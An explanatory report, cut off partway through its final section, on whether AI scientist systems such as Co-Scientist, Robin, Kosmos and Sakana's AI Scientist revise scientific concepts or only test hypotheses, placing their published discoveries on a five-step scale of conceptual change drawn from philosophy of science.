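# Do automated research systems revise concepts or only test hypotheses?

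## What it means to revise a concept

An AI scientist is a system of language models and software tools that carries out several stages of research, from the first idea to the analysis or the finished paper, with little human help. A co-scientist does less, proposing and ranking hypotheses for a research goal set by a human, who then selects among them and tests them. Google's Co-Scientist is an example, while Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, also analyses experimental data. Developers have built many such systems since 2024. They clearly generate hypotheses and help to test them, but it is much less clear whether they ever introduce a new concept or change an old one.

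Science has needed both to test hypotheses and to revise concepts. Physicians who explained disease by an imbalance of four bodily fluids refined their purges and bloodletting for centuries, but that refinement alone would not have produced the idea of a germ. Whether automated research systems revise concepts also matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Its central terms, such as deception, honesty and scheming, are still unsettled, and one proposal is that AI systems should help settle them.

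An AI scientist is built on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) describes how such a model becomes an agent when another program runs it in a loop. On each pass, the model receives the user's request, a summary of earlier passes and the latest result from its environment. It writes some reasoning, then code that calls a tool, such as a literature search or a statistics package. The program runs the code and includes the output in the next pass. The loop ends when the model writes an answer that contains no code.

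All of this happens within a framing, which is the research's question, vocabulary, variables and measure of success. A biologist who asks which existing drugs might protect a certain type of cell, as scored by a certain assay, has supplied the framing before the loop starts.

### The easy problem and the hard problem

In *Artificial intelligence for science*, Battleday and Gershman (2024) distinguish working within a framing of a problem from creating that framing. In what they call the easy problem of science, a scientist has already specified pairs (*x*, *y*) of inputs and true outputs, a set *F* of permitted theories, and a loss function *L* that scores a theory's output against the truth. The task is to find the theory *f* in *F* that minimises the total of *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*). This can take years of engineering, and it counts as easy only because what needs optimising is clear from the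 start.

The hard problem is to come up with *x*, *y*, *F* and *L*. Battleday and Gershman divide it into deciding which phenomena a theory should explain and deciding which constraints existing knowledge puts on the theory. Scientists often find partway through that they have been solving the wrong problem, and go back to specify it again.

AlphaFold2, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, illustrates the division. It cut the average error from about 0.3 to 0.1 nanometres, which made its predictions precise enough for biologists to use. But the original folding problem concerned the path by which an unfolded chain reaches its final shape. AlphaFold2's developers replaced it with the related problem of predicting only the final shape, because sequence data were abundant and neural networks suited them. Humans made that decision, and as a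 result the program does not model how folding happens and does poorly on proteins with no known relatives.

Battleday and Gershman concluded in 2024 that the hard problem is beyond current algorithms. None of the three programs they examine is a language-model agent, so their conclusion still needs to be checked against newer systems. The hard problem is also broader than concept revision. Battleday and Gershman count a graduate student looking for a workable topic as facing it, and most such students find one without needing a new concept. A finer measure is needed to distinguish these students from someone who revises concepts, as Lavoisier did.

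### Degrees of conceptual change

The philosopher Paul Thagard (1990) argued that conceptual change is more than belief revision and comes in degrees, which he illustrated with the history of the concept of an acid. Belief revision means changing one's confidence in a claim because of evidence, while the terms of the claim keep their meaning. For example, a chemist revises a belief by becoming less sure that a given liquid is an acid, but revises the concept by changing what makes something an acid.

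Thagard's 1992 book pictures a body of knowledge as a network. Its nodes are concepts and individual objects, and its links record kinds (a canary is a kind of bird), parts (a beak is part of a bird), rules (canaries are yellow) and instances (Tweety is a canary). Changes to the network differ in which links they disturb. Bozdag and De Benedetto (2022), in *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge*, restate his ordering from mildest to most radical, merging two grades of rule into one:

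1. Adding an instance: that blob in the distance is a whale.
2. Adding a rule: whales eat sardines.
3. Adding a part: whales have spleens.
4. Adding a kind: a dolphin is a kind of whale.
5. Adding a concept: "narwhal", or "sound wave".
6. Collapsing a distinction, as Darwin did with species and varieties.
7. Moving a concept to another branch of the classification, as Darwin did when he placed humans among the animals.
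8. Changing the principle that organises the whole classification, as when Darwin replaced likeness of form with common descent.

According to Thagard, theories of belief revision can handle only the first two. Someone can add a fact about sardines and leave everything else in place. Moving humans to a new branch changes what can be inferred about them from the categories above, so many links have to change together.

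### Exploring a space and changing it

Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist, instead began by asking what a person was able to think beforehand. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she describes a conceptual space as a structured style of thought shared by a group, such as a theory in chemistry, a school of painting or the limerick. Exploratory creativity means finding new things within that space. She compares it to a driver leaving the motorway and finding a pretty village that was already on the map. Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so that people can have ideas that the old style of thinking ruled out.

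Boden also recognises a more modest form of creativity, the unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas, as when a physicist likens an atom to the solar system. She argues that creativity is a matter of degree, and she distinguishes an idea that is new to the person who has it from one that is new in history. This distinction is hard to apply to a language model trained on much of the scientific literature. Its training data may include almost any published idea, so an apparent rediscovery could be recall.

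Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, held that AI can model all three forms of creativity, including the transformational kind. Franceschelli and Musolesi think that today's language-model agents stop short of transformation, because everything an agent does, including writing new tools for itself, comes from a probabilistic model of existing human language. Their argument is based on how the agents work, and it would be stronger if a test supported it. They concede that how to test for transformation is an open problem and perhaps an unsolvable one.

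### A five-step scale

Neither scheme fits the output of AI scientists without changes. Thagard's requires a map of the conceptual system before and after the change, which nobody has for most fields. Boden's main distinction has only two categories, and several would be more useful. The scale below borrows from both schemes, but it was created for this report and is not established in the literature.

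1. **Search over given options.** Chemists screen a library of compounds for one that kills the tuberculosis bacterium.
2. **New hypothesis in existing terms.** Bacteria cause peptic ulcers. This surprised many physicians, but they already had the words "bacteria" and "ulcer" and knew what it meant for one to cause the other.
3. **New measure for an existing concept.** The thermoscope, a liquid-filled glass tube with no numbers on it, gave people a new way to compare warmth.
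4. **New concept.** James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic field brought magnets, electric currents and light under one account, from which physicists went on to predict radio waves.
5. **Redefinition or replacement of a concept.** Nineteenth-century physicians began to sort infectious diseases by microbe instead of by symptom, and consumption and scrofula, until then two diseases, became one: tuberculosis.

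The bottom two steps are exploration in Boden's sense. They cover the first four of Thagard's degrees, although Thagard himself held that adding new parts or new kinds goes beyond belief revision. But anyone who already has the concepts "whale" and "spleen" can state that whales have spleens, which seems more relevant to judging an AI scientist. Step 4 is the addition of a new concept, which is also one of Thagard's degrees. Step 5 combines his last three degrees and is the clearest case of Boden's transformation, although a new concept at step 4 can also allow ideas that nobody could have had before.

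Step 3 comes from neither author. It is a separate step because a new measure is easy to mistake for a new concept, and because problems with old concepts have often begun with a new measure in the history of science.

A higher step means that more of the framing changed, not that the science is better. A redefinition can be worthless, while a plain search can find a life-saving antibiotic.

### New concept or new name

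A language model can coin hundreds of terms in an afternoon, but relabelling, or giving a known idea a new name, does not count as a step on the scale. A new concept has to group cases that people had not grouped before and help predict or explain something that the old terms did not.

One test of whether a new term revises a concept is whether it groups cases differently. Thagard's book, in a passage that ISSS's *Conceptual Changes (Thagard)* reproduces, describes two ways this happens. In coalescence, a new and broader kind unites two things that people had considered distinct. In differentiation, one kind splits into two. A new term that picks out exactly the same cases as an old one is a synonym. A second test is whether the regrouping lets anyone predict or explain something. A category of "substances discovered on a Tuesday" groups cases in a new way but fails this test.

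Whether other researchers go on to use the term is also evidence, though weaker. Researchers can overlook a good concept for decades or take up a bad one because it is fashionable, and they have had hardly any time to adopt the vocabulary of a system that came out last year.

An old program called STAHLp shows that adding a name can fall far short of forming a concept. Rose and Langley wrote it to model the discovery of oxygen. As Battleday and Gershman recount, it starts from two beliefs of eighteenth-century chemistry. The first, from Georg Ernst Stahl, is that mercury consists of calx of mercury (now called mercury oxide) and phlogiston, an inflammable earth that metals supposedly lose on heating. The second, from Joseph Priestley's experiments, is that calx of mercury consists of mercury and a colourless gas. The program combines the two, derives an equation with nothing on one side,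 and registers an inconsistency. It then generates possible repairs and keeps the one that affects the fewest other statements. That repair adds "oxygen" to Stahl's belief.

The programmers supplied most of what makes this look like discovery. STAHLp accepts any substance name in any equation, but chemists in continental Europe did not think that air entered into chemical combinations. It rejects equations that fail to balance, but many chemists of the time thought that matter could dissipate to nothing. It is also given two tidy facts from a large and contradictory record. Antoine Lavoisier had to make air a chemical substance, start weighing it along with the solids and liquids, and treat conservation of mass as a working tool. He ended by reversing the old classification, so that air and water, formerly elements, became compound, and carbon, formerly compound, became an element. On the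 five-step scale, Lavoisier reached step 5, while STAHLp made a step-2 repair in a vocabulary that already had his results built into it.

A more recent case is closer to the boundary between testing a hypothesis and revising a concept. Champion's *Strong Novelty Regained* describes a search algorithm that Krenn and colleagues used to look for new quantum-optics experiments by rearranging crystals, beam splitters and prisms. The search allowed two crystals, and the team expected each to produce photon pairs entangled in three dimensions, for a maximum of 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. The algorithm found a design with ten, and the physicists traced the extra dimension to an event in which both crystals emit photons at the same time and the photons' paths overlap.

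Other physicists had published the underlying technique in 1991 and used it in imaging and spectroscopy. It still seems fair to call "Entanglement by Path Identity" a new concept rather than a new label, because Krenn and colleagues, who named it, applied the idea to other experimental set-ups, and it explained a result that the old way of counting ruled out. The algorithm searched the options it was given, and people formed the concept from what it found. With any system of this kind, it is worth recording which steps the system took and which people took.

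### How a concept corrects its own starting point

The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes concepts developing more gradually than Lavoisier's story may suggest, a process he named epistemic iteration in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. According to the definition quoted in lecture notes from NYU, knowledge advances in stages, each building on the one before and serving some epistemic goal better. Researchers use a concept or standard that they know to be imperfect to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first.

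Chang came to this through a puzzle about thermometers, which he explains in The HPS Podcast's interview *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. A mercury thermometer is trustworthy only if mercury expands evenly as temperature rises. Checking that requires plotting the volume of mercury against the true temperature, which nobody can measure without a thermometer they already trust. A good theory of heat might settle the matter, but building one requires reliable thermometers.

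People got out of the circle by starting with the standard they had inherited, the bodily sensation of hot and cold. They accepted the thermoscope because its liquid rose when things felt warmer and fell when they felt colder. But the two conflict when someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a lukewarm bucket. The same water feels cold to one hand and warm to the other, while the thermoscope gives one reading. Investigators sided with the instrument because it was consistent, even though its agreement with sensation had been their only reason to trust it. People could then use the instrument to correct their sensations. For example, someone who shivers while the reading on a room thermometer stays the same concludes that he has a fever.

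Instrument makers next added a numbered scale to the tube. They marked fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and divided the distance between them into equal degrees. But mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at both fixed points disagreed in between, so they gave different temperatures for the same bath of water. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault looked for the type of thermometer whose readings agreed best from one instrument to the next. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* calls this comparability a minimal condition for treating something as a measurable quantity. Air thermometers agreed with each other better than the other types did. Regnault had no final proof, because he could always vary some further condition, and at some point he had to judge that the agreement was good enough to work with.

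That still left temperature tied to the behaviour of one substance. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition that did not depend on any substance, and according to the NYU notes he gave two. The later one uses an ideal, reversible heat engine. If the engine takes in heat *Q*₁ from a hot body and gives out heat *Q*₂ to a cold one, the ratio of the two bodies' temperatures is defined as the ratio of the heats: *T*₁/*T*₂ = *Q*₁/*Q*₂. Nobody can build such an engine, so experimenters took the air thermometer as a first approximation and calculated small corrections to it from the theory of heat, which they had built with the help of air thermometers.

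The thermoscope was a step-3 change and Thomson's definition was a step-5 change, and no single round between them looks like a revolution. Each round needed an inherited standard, a conflict that exposed the standard's faults, and some way to judge that the replacement was better. Boden notes that programs that randomly alter their own rules easily produce transformed styles of image, but that it is hard to state what would make one result better than another. In her examples, a human selects the better results.

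Iteration can also fail. Chang's example is alchemy, a starting point that led to many useful things but not to gold. Chang admits that he now sees epistemic iteration almost everywhere and wonders whether he is just fitting every case to a favourite idea, but he concludes that the pattern is pervasive. A sceptic could fairly reply that a pattern which fits nearly every case of learning explains little about any of them. That is a reason to look separately for the inherited standard, the conflict and the judgement before calling anything an instance of epistemic iteration.

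### Whether there is a line to draw

Testing a hypothesis and changing a concept may not be separate activities. Lavoisier's claim that air enters a metal on heating was a hypothesis he tested by weighing, but it also redefined air. Lecture notes from the University of Sussex's *Generative Creativity* course argue more generally, against Boden, that transforming a conceptual space can be viewed as exploration one level up, through a space whose members are themselves conceptual spaces. *The transformational creativity hypothesis*, a paper on how to make Boden's ideas testable, finds "conceptual space" and "transformation" too vaguely defined to support claims that evidence could refute.

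Bozdag and De Benedetto built a procedure for revising concept networks like Thagard's. The classification must remain a tree, with a single path from every concept to the top. Suppose someone who classifies whales as fish learns that they are mammals. The new link gives "whale" two paths to the top, so the procedure must drop one to restore the tree. Such operations reproduce every degree of change on Thagard's list except the last, the switch of organising principle, so rules may be able to produce radical conceptual change. But Bozdag and De Benedetto achieved this only by revising concepts instead of beliefs, so their system keeps Thagard's distinction between the two kinds of revision.

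The philosopher Emanuele Ratti argued in 2020 that machine learning cannot change the basic concepts of biology, because people must use those same concepts to label the training data or interpret the results. Champion replies that he draws too sharp a line between identifying a phenomenon and refining the account of it. Her example is a neural network from 2018 that learned to predict where earthquake aftershocks occur. It scored 0.849 on a scale where chance is 0.5, against 0.583 for existing theory. Geophysicists then used its predictions to isolate three physical quantities that account for nearly all the variation in those predictions. The old labels did not prevent new science, but "aftershock" kept its meaning, and the work is at step 2 on the five-step scale. Champion's reply shows that inherited concepts leave room for change, but her example does not show a machine changing them.

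A graded scale can accept most of this. If the steps shade into each other, some results will fall between two steps, and reasonable people will place them differently, but screening a compound library will still be clearly different from reclassifying every infectious disease. The scale does need a fixed baseline, because an idea can be old in one field and new in another. This report uses the vocabulary that the relevant field already had in print. A verdict on a single paper can also miss a slow change, as grading thermometry one instrument at a time would have done.

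### Two meanings of "conceptual"

The word "conceptual" has a second use in alignment that can cause confusion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written on whether AI systems could automate alignment research, calls research conceptual when neither experiments nor formal proof can easily check it. This use describes how hard an answer is to verify, regardless of whether any concepts change. An essay that weighs how likely an AI system is to resist being switched off may be conceptual in Carlsmith's sense and still use every term as its readers already do. Regnault's work on thermometers was part of a deep revision of the concept of temperature, but it was not conceptual in Carlsmith's sense, because it relied on measurements that other physicists could repeat.

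## What the best-known systems discovered, and in whose terms

Automated systems were revising scientific beliefs before large language models existed. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, a laboratory robot that his group used to study what yeast genes do. Adam represented background biology and competing hypotheses in logic, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses, and updated the probability of each one based on the results. Adam could raise the probability that a certain gene made a certain enzyme, but people had supplied the concepts "gene" and "enzyme", and adjusting probabilities could not alter them.

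A language-model system writes in English and is not tied to a fixed notation in this way. To judge whether one has changed a concept, it helps to ask who set the research question, who supplied the vocabulary, what the system added, and which step of the five-step scale the result reached.

### A tournament of ideas

Google published a preprint on Co-Scientist in February 2025 and a paper in *Nature* in May 2026. A scientist types in a research goal, such as finding new drug targets for a disease. A supervisor agent then splits the goal into tasks for several specialised agents, all based on Google's Gemini model. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes what each of them does:

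1. The generation agent searches the literature and proposes areas to focus on and hypotheses within them.
2. The reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer and judges each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty. In the most thorough kind of review in the preprint, it breaks a hypothesis down into its underlying assumptions and checks them one at a time.
3. The proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, which helps the system cover a wide range of ideas.
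4. The ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses compete in pairs. For the leading ones, it simulates a debate between scientists before picking a winner.
5. The evolution agent refines or combines the top-ranked hypotheses, and the results enter the tournament as new competitors.
6. The meta-review agent looks for patterns in the debates, such as a flaw that keeps coming up, and passes them on to the other agents for the next round. At the end it writes the proposal that the scientist reads.

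The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. In the standard version, a hypothesis with rating *R*₁ has an expected score against one with rating *R*₂ of

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)).

After a match, a hypothesis's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, *E* is the expected score, and *K* is a constant. A new hypothesis rated 1,200 has an expected score of 0.24 against one rated 1,400. Its rating rises by 0.76*K* if it wins and falls by only 0.24*K* if it loses, so a good hypothesis added late can climb quickly.

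Gemini judges the tournament, so ideas win by being convincing to a language model. Google's researchers found that higher ratings went with more correct answers on a set of difficult science questions. But those questions had known answers in established terms, so the result is little evidence of how an unfamiliar concept would rank.

The tournament may favour familiar concepts. According to Google DeepMind, most of the system's computation goes into verifying hypotheses, which includes checking them against the scientific literature and data. In the 1770s, the same procedure would have checked Lavoisier's ideas about air against a literature based on phlogiston theory. But the reflection agent also looks for novelty, and a good debate might show the merits of a strange idea. Google has not reported a test for bias towards familiar concepts.

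None of these agents has the job of changing the research goal. The evolution agent changes hypotheses, and the meta-review agent changes the advice that other agents receive, but both work towards the goal that the scientist typed in. The scientist can read the output and come back with a better question, so the system may prompt a change of framing, but a person has to make it. Gary Peltz of Stanford University, who used the system to study liver disease, told PsyPost (*Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*) that this kind of back-and-forth is usually important for defining the question.

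### Borrowed tails

The best-known test of Co-Scientist concerns phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a capsid, a shell that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA that use phages to travel from cell to cell. Microbiologists call these phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or PICIs. They found that one family makes its own capsids but no tails, and they named its members capsid-forming PICIs, or cf-PICIs.

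José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London wanted to know how cf-PICIs had spread to so many species of bacteria. The spread was puzzling because a phage's tail usually fits only a narrow range of hosts. Work on these elements had begun in 2015, and after years of experiments the team found that cf-PICIs attach their capsids to the tails of many different phages, and that each new type of tail lets them into different bacteria.

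The team had not yet published its answer when it put the question to Co-Scientist. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) attributes the delay to a pending patent and reports that the system received only the research question, the study's introduction and the list of references. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, the microbiologists report that the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer. They also assessed the next four hypotheses and found that some of the five opened new lines of research in their laboratories. An online discussion titled *sparks of original thought* quotes Penadés as saying that his team had never thought of one of these and was now working on it.

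How impressive this is depends on how much the earlier papers had already revealed. In 2023 the team had published a paper on how this family of elements "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature", and Co-Scientist had that paper. The system therefore did not have to come up with the idea of stealing tails, only to work out that the tails could come from a wider range of phages than the researchers had supposed. In 2023 the researchers thought that a cf-PICI could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés told New Scientist that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and that the system had put the bits together.

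Combining scattered findings can still produce a discovery. King recalls that Don Swanson showed this in 1986, when he linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of blood circulation. Some papers connected fish oil with blood viscosity and others connected blood viscosity with the syndrome, but nobody had published a link between fish oil and the syndrome. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons she was not surprised that an AI could produce new knowledge by combining existing information.

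Co-Scientist may have succeeded because it never made an assumption that may have held the researchers back, that the tails had to come from the same cell. This would have made its task easier. The advantage might be common, since experts in any field pick up assumptions that they no longer notice. But never making an assumption is different from recognising one, finding that it conflicts with the evidence and replacing it. A system that succeeds by overlooking a supposed limitation may just as easily ignore one that turns out to be real.

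Either way, the result is at step 2. The microbiologists had already done the conceptual work by separating cf-PICIs from other islands and recognising that they took tails from phages, and they asked the question in those terms. Co-Scientist added a hypothesis about where the tails come from, which did not change what "cf-PICI", "tail" and "capsid" mean.

### Drugs for leukaemia and liver scarring

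The medical results came from narrower questions. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, the scientists asked which existing drugs might work against it. They reviewed Co-Scientist's suggestions and chose which to test on cancer cells in the laboratory. In the 2025 preprint by Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, three of the first five drugs tested inhibited the cells. One of these, the melanoma drug binimetinib, halved the cells' viability in one cell line at a concentration of only 7 nanomolar.

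This is a search over given options, at step 1. The scientists then asked for candidates with no earlier evidence of use against this leukaemia, and one suggestion was KIRA6, an experimental compound. It halved cell viability at 13 nanomolar in one cell line, but needed 517 and 817 nanomolar to do so in two others. KIRA6 blocks a protein that helps cells cope with badly folded proteins, so proposing it against leukaemia is arguably a new hypothesis, at step 2. Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026) notes that the leukaemia treatments would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment.

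Peltz told PsyPost that his team gave Co-Scientist a single, carefully prepared prompt for its work on liver fibrosis, in which the organ fills with scar tissue. The prompt specified the area to work on, epigenomic effects, which are changes in how cells switch genes on and off without altering the DNA sequence. It also specified the method, testing drugs on human liver organoids, which are small lumps of liver tissue grown in the laboratory.

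Co-Scientist proposed three classes of protein as targets, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in the organoids. One of these drugs was vorinostat, which doctors already used for a type of lymphoma. It reduced by 91% the changes in DNA packaging that a scarring signal caused in the cells. These results may prove medically useful, but Peltz's prompt had fixed the kind of explanation and the measure of success, and drug developers already knew the three protein classes, so the choice of targets reached step 2 at most.

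### Choosing the target and the test

In FutureHouse's main demonstration of Robin, researchers gave it only the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature and proposed several mechanisms that a treatment might act on, and a language model compared them in pairs. The top-ranked mechanism involved the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the eye's light-sensing cells. Cells in this layer engulf and digest the worn-out tips of the light-sensing cells, a process called phagocytosis, and Robin suggested looking for drugs that increase this process.

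Robin then proposed a laboratory test for phagocytosis and a list of drugs to try. People carried out the experiments and Robin analysed the data. In the first round, a compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK increased phagocytosis. Robin suggested sequencing the RNA of the treated cells to find out why, and its analysis picked out increased activity in *ABCA1*, the gene for a pump that moves cholesterol and other fats out of cells. This result looked promising because fatty deposits build up under the retina in this disease. Robin also proposed more drugs. One of them, a ROCK inhibitor called ripasudil that Japanese doctors already used for glaucoma, performed well in the same test.

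Nature Asia describes the drug as one that nobody had previously proposed for the condition. The pairing of drug and disease was new, but every term in the proposal was already standard, and "phagocytosis" and "ROCK inhibitor" kept their existing meanings. The *ABCA1* result suggests a new drug target of a familiar kind, so both the proposal and this result are at step 2.

Robin still framed more of its problem than Co-Scientist did in the liver study. Robin chose which process to study and how to measure success, whereas Peltz specified both the area and the experimental system for Co-Scientist. In Battleday and Gershman's terms, Robin filled in part of the hard problem itself. But it chose from mechanisms and tests that biologists had already described, so the extra freedom did not place its result higher on the scale. Inventing a better way to measure what goes wrong in these cells would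 have been step 3.

### Analysis and interpretation

Kosmos is a system from Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse. Given a dataset and an open-ended objective, it can work for up to 12 hours. Many agents search the literature and analyse the data in parallel, sharing their findings through a structured record that Kosmos uses to plan the next round of tasks. Mitchener and colleagues report in *Kosmos* (2025) that an average run reads about 1,500 papers and executes about 42,000 lines of code.

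Kosmos's developers report seven discoveries, made with outside scientists. Three reproduced results human researchers had already reached. For example, Kosmos found that humidity during one stage of manufacture strongly affects the performance of a type of solar cell. The developers present the other four as new contributions. One concerned the entorhinal cortex, a part of the brain that Alzheimer's disease damages early. Kosmos found that ageing neurons there had reduced activity in genes for enzymes that keep a certain lipid on the inner side of the cell membrane. When the lipid appears on the outside, it can prompt immune cells to engulf the neuron. Kosmos suggested that this helps explain why these neurons are vulnerable. The hypothesis is fairly rich, but it is framed in existing terms.

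Another of the four comes closer to step 3. The researchers wanted to know the order in which proteins change as tau, the protein that forms tangles in Alzheimer's disease, builds up in neurons. Kosmos used segmented regression, which fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint:

*y* = *a* + *bx* + *c* · max(0, *x* − *p*).

Here *y* is the level of a protein, *x* is how far the disease has advanced, and *p* is the point at which the trend changes. Comparing *p* across proteins gives an estimate of which changes come first. The developers call this a new analytical method for the problem, and it does give researchers a new way to compare the timing of events. However, statisticians have used segmented regression for decades, and researchers were already asking which change comes first. It seems fairest to place the result between steps 2 and 3.

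The developers also asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of Kosmos's reports. The scientists judged 79.4% of them accurate overall, including 85.5% of the statements about data analysis and 82.1% of the claims from the literature, but only 57.9% of the statements that combined or interpreted findings. The percentages imply that about 11 of 19 statements in this last group were judged accurate, so a few different verdicts would change its figure a lot.

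Revising a concept requires deciding what a set of results means, and Kosmos was least reliable at that. This isn't direct evidence about concepts, though, because an interpretation can overstate a correlation or pick the wrong cause without changing any concept, and a correct interpretation can also use only existing concepts. But the figure suggests that readers should check any unfamiliar concept in such a report more carefully than the statistics around it.

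### Papers from templates

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built its AI Scientist to write complete papers about machine learning. UBC Science's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026) describes the version in *Nature* as developing an idea, testing it, writing the paper and evaluating that paper without human help. The system can run its own experiments because machine learning experiments are done on computers.

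Version 1, from August 2024, started from templates, each containing working code that ran a small experiment with a popular method. The developers provided one for diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, one for small language models, and one for grokking, in which a neural network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. The system proposed changes to the code, ran the experiments in sequence, kept notes and wrote a paper in the style of a machine-learning conference.

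Like most such systems, it also checked whether its ideas were new. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) points out that these checks determine which ideas receive computing time and human attention.

One of the resulting papers introduced "adaptive dual-scale denoising", which splits a diffusion model into two branches, one meant for the overall shape of the data and one for the details, and learns how much weight to give each. After examining the paper closely, the developers found the direction interesting but noted that the design resembled a mixture of experts, an arrangement already common in language models in which different parts of a network specialise. They also thought the claim about overall shape and details needed more rigorous investigation. The method is a new application of a familiar design if the branches divide the work as the paper claims, and otherwise "dual-scale"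 is only a label for that design.

Version 2, from April 2025, did not need templates. It wrote its own starting code and used a tree search, trying several versions of an experiment and continuing from the more promising ones. The developers chose three of its papers and, with the organisers' agreement, submitted them to a workshop on deep learning ideas that had not worked as expected, held at the International Conference on Learning Representations. Reviewers gave one paper an average score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it as planned.

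That paper tested "compositional regularisation", a penalty on large changes in a network's internal state from one step of a sequence to the next. The penalty was meant to help the network handle new combinations of familiar parts, but it did not produce the hoped-for improvement. Merity, McCann and Socher had published a penalty of much the same form in 2017, called temporal activation regularisation, so the new name did not describe a new class of methods. The later paper used the penalty for a different purpose, so the hypothesis that it would help with new combinations may have been new.

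Both versions therefore produced work at step 2, with some relabelling. The vocabulary and the measures of success came from machine-learning research, and the developers chose the templates or the workshop's theme. Version 2 shows that removing the template isn't enough to change the level of the result, since it had more freedom in what to study and still tested another variation on a known method.

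Tie, Zhou and Sun (2025), in *A Survey of AI Scientists*, found a similar design across more than 50 systems. They divide the work into literature review, idea generation, preparing experiments, running experiments, scientific writing and producing the finished paper. A system could in principle rethink its terms during any of these stages, but no stage is specifically for doing so.

### A new thing and a new concept

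A discovery in nature can look more conceptual than a new training penalty. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said its Claude model had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

A discovery can be "novel" in two senses. A biologist who finds an unknown species of beetle has found something new, but the concepts "beetle" and "species" stay the same. Other discoveries need a new category before anyone understands them. In 1987, Japanese researchers noticed odd repeated sequences in the DNA of a bacterium. It took about twenty years for other scientists to show that such repeats, by then known as CRISPR, were part of an immune system that keeps a record of past viruses. The new concept, that bacteria could acquire immunity, explained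 why pieces of viral DNA sat between the repeats.

An enzyme system can be new without its discovery ranking high on the scale. If biologists can describe the system fully with existing categories of enzymes, then proposing what it does is a step-2 hypothesis. The discovery would reach step 4 only if it led to a new concept, as the work on CRISPR did.

The Copenhagen group's account raises a separate problem about credit. Someone has to recognise that certain enzymes belong together before calling them a system. If the group had already done this and told Claude, then people formed the concept, however much Claude added about how the enzymes work. The cf-PICI case raises the same problem, but there the microbiologists published an account of the test, so readers can compare what the AI was given with what it produced. To judge who formed the concept in the enzyme case, a record of what the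 group shared with Claude would be more useful than the announcement.

### What case reports leave out

The Kosmos method falls between steps 2 and 3, and the enzyme system is hard to place. None of the other cases clearly rises above step 2. These placements do not measure what the systems can do.

The developers chose the cases. Google worked with scientists who had suitable problems, rather than drawing research questions at random and reporting every answer. Its list of contributors to Co-Scientist includes Penadés, Costa and Peltz. Liakata called the study more of a "showcase paper". It is reasonable for a developer to publish such a paper about a new tool, but it leaves out how often the tool produced nothing useful. The reports on Sakana's workshop submissions and Kosmos's statements do give totals (three and 102), but Sakana's developers had picked the three papers from a larger set.

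This bias would normally make the systems look better than they are. If one of them had produced a concept that biologists found useful, its developers would have had good reason to feature it prominently. The lack of such a case among hand-picked successes is therefore some evidence that it rarely happens. King thinks that progress towards automating Nobel-quality discoveries is ahead of schedule, but he says that getting a machine to transform its own representational language and invent concepts its designers did not specify is still an unresolved challenge.

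There is also a bias in the other direction. The microbiologists behind the cf-PICI test note that an AI-generated hypothesis can take decades to validate, which is why they used a question whose answer they already knew. Other developers chose questions that a test on cells or a computer experiment could answer within months. It is easy to see that a drug kills leukaemia cells in a dish, but a new way to classify leukaemias might need years of use before anyone could tell whether it was an improvement. Even a good one would therefore be unlikely to appear in a launch paper.

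The systems also had little reason to question the framing. They were told to find drugs, explain a result, analyse a dataset or improve an algorithm, and their test scores depended on doing so. The microbiologists asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs spread between species of bacteria, not whether "cf-PICI" was a good category.

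## Large comparisons of AI and human research ideas

To find out how often AI scientists produce something new, researchers have to collect many of their ideas, including the dull ones, rather than hand-picked successes, and compare them with people's ideas. Several teams have done this since 2024. Some explicitly told the systems to be original, which the scientists in the launch papers mostly had no reason to do. No program can count new concepts, so each team used a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that nobody can measure directly.

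### Ratings before and after the work

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) reported the first large comparison in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Forty-nine of them each wrote a research idea, and a language model wrote ideas on the same topics. Reviewers who did not know where an idea came from rated the AI ideas more novel, at about 5.6 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.8 for the human ideas.

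This result became famous, but the human ideas were not the participants' best. Most participants came up with their idea on the spot for the study. Reviewers also saw only proposals, so they had to guess how the research would turn out.

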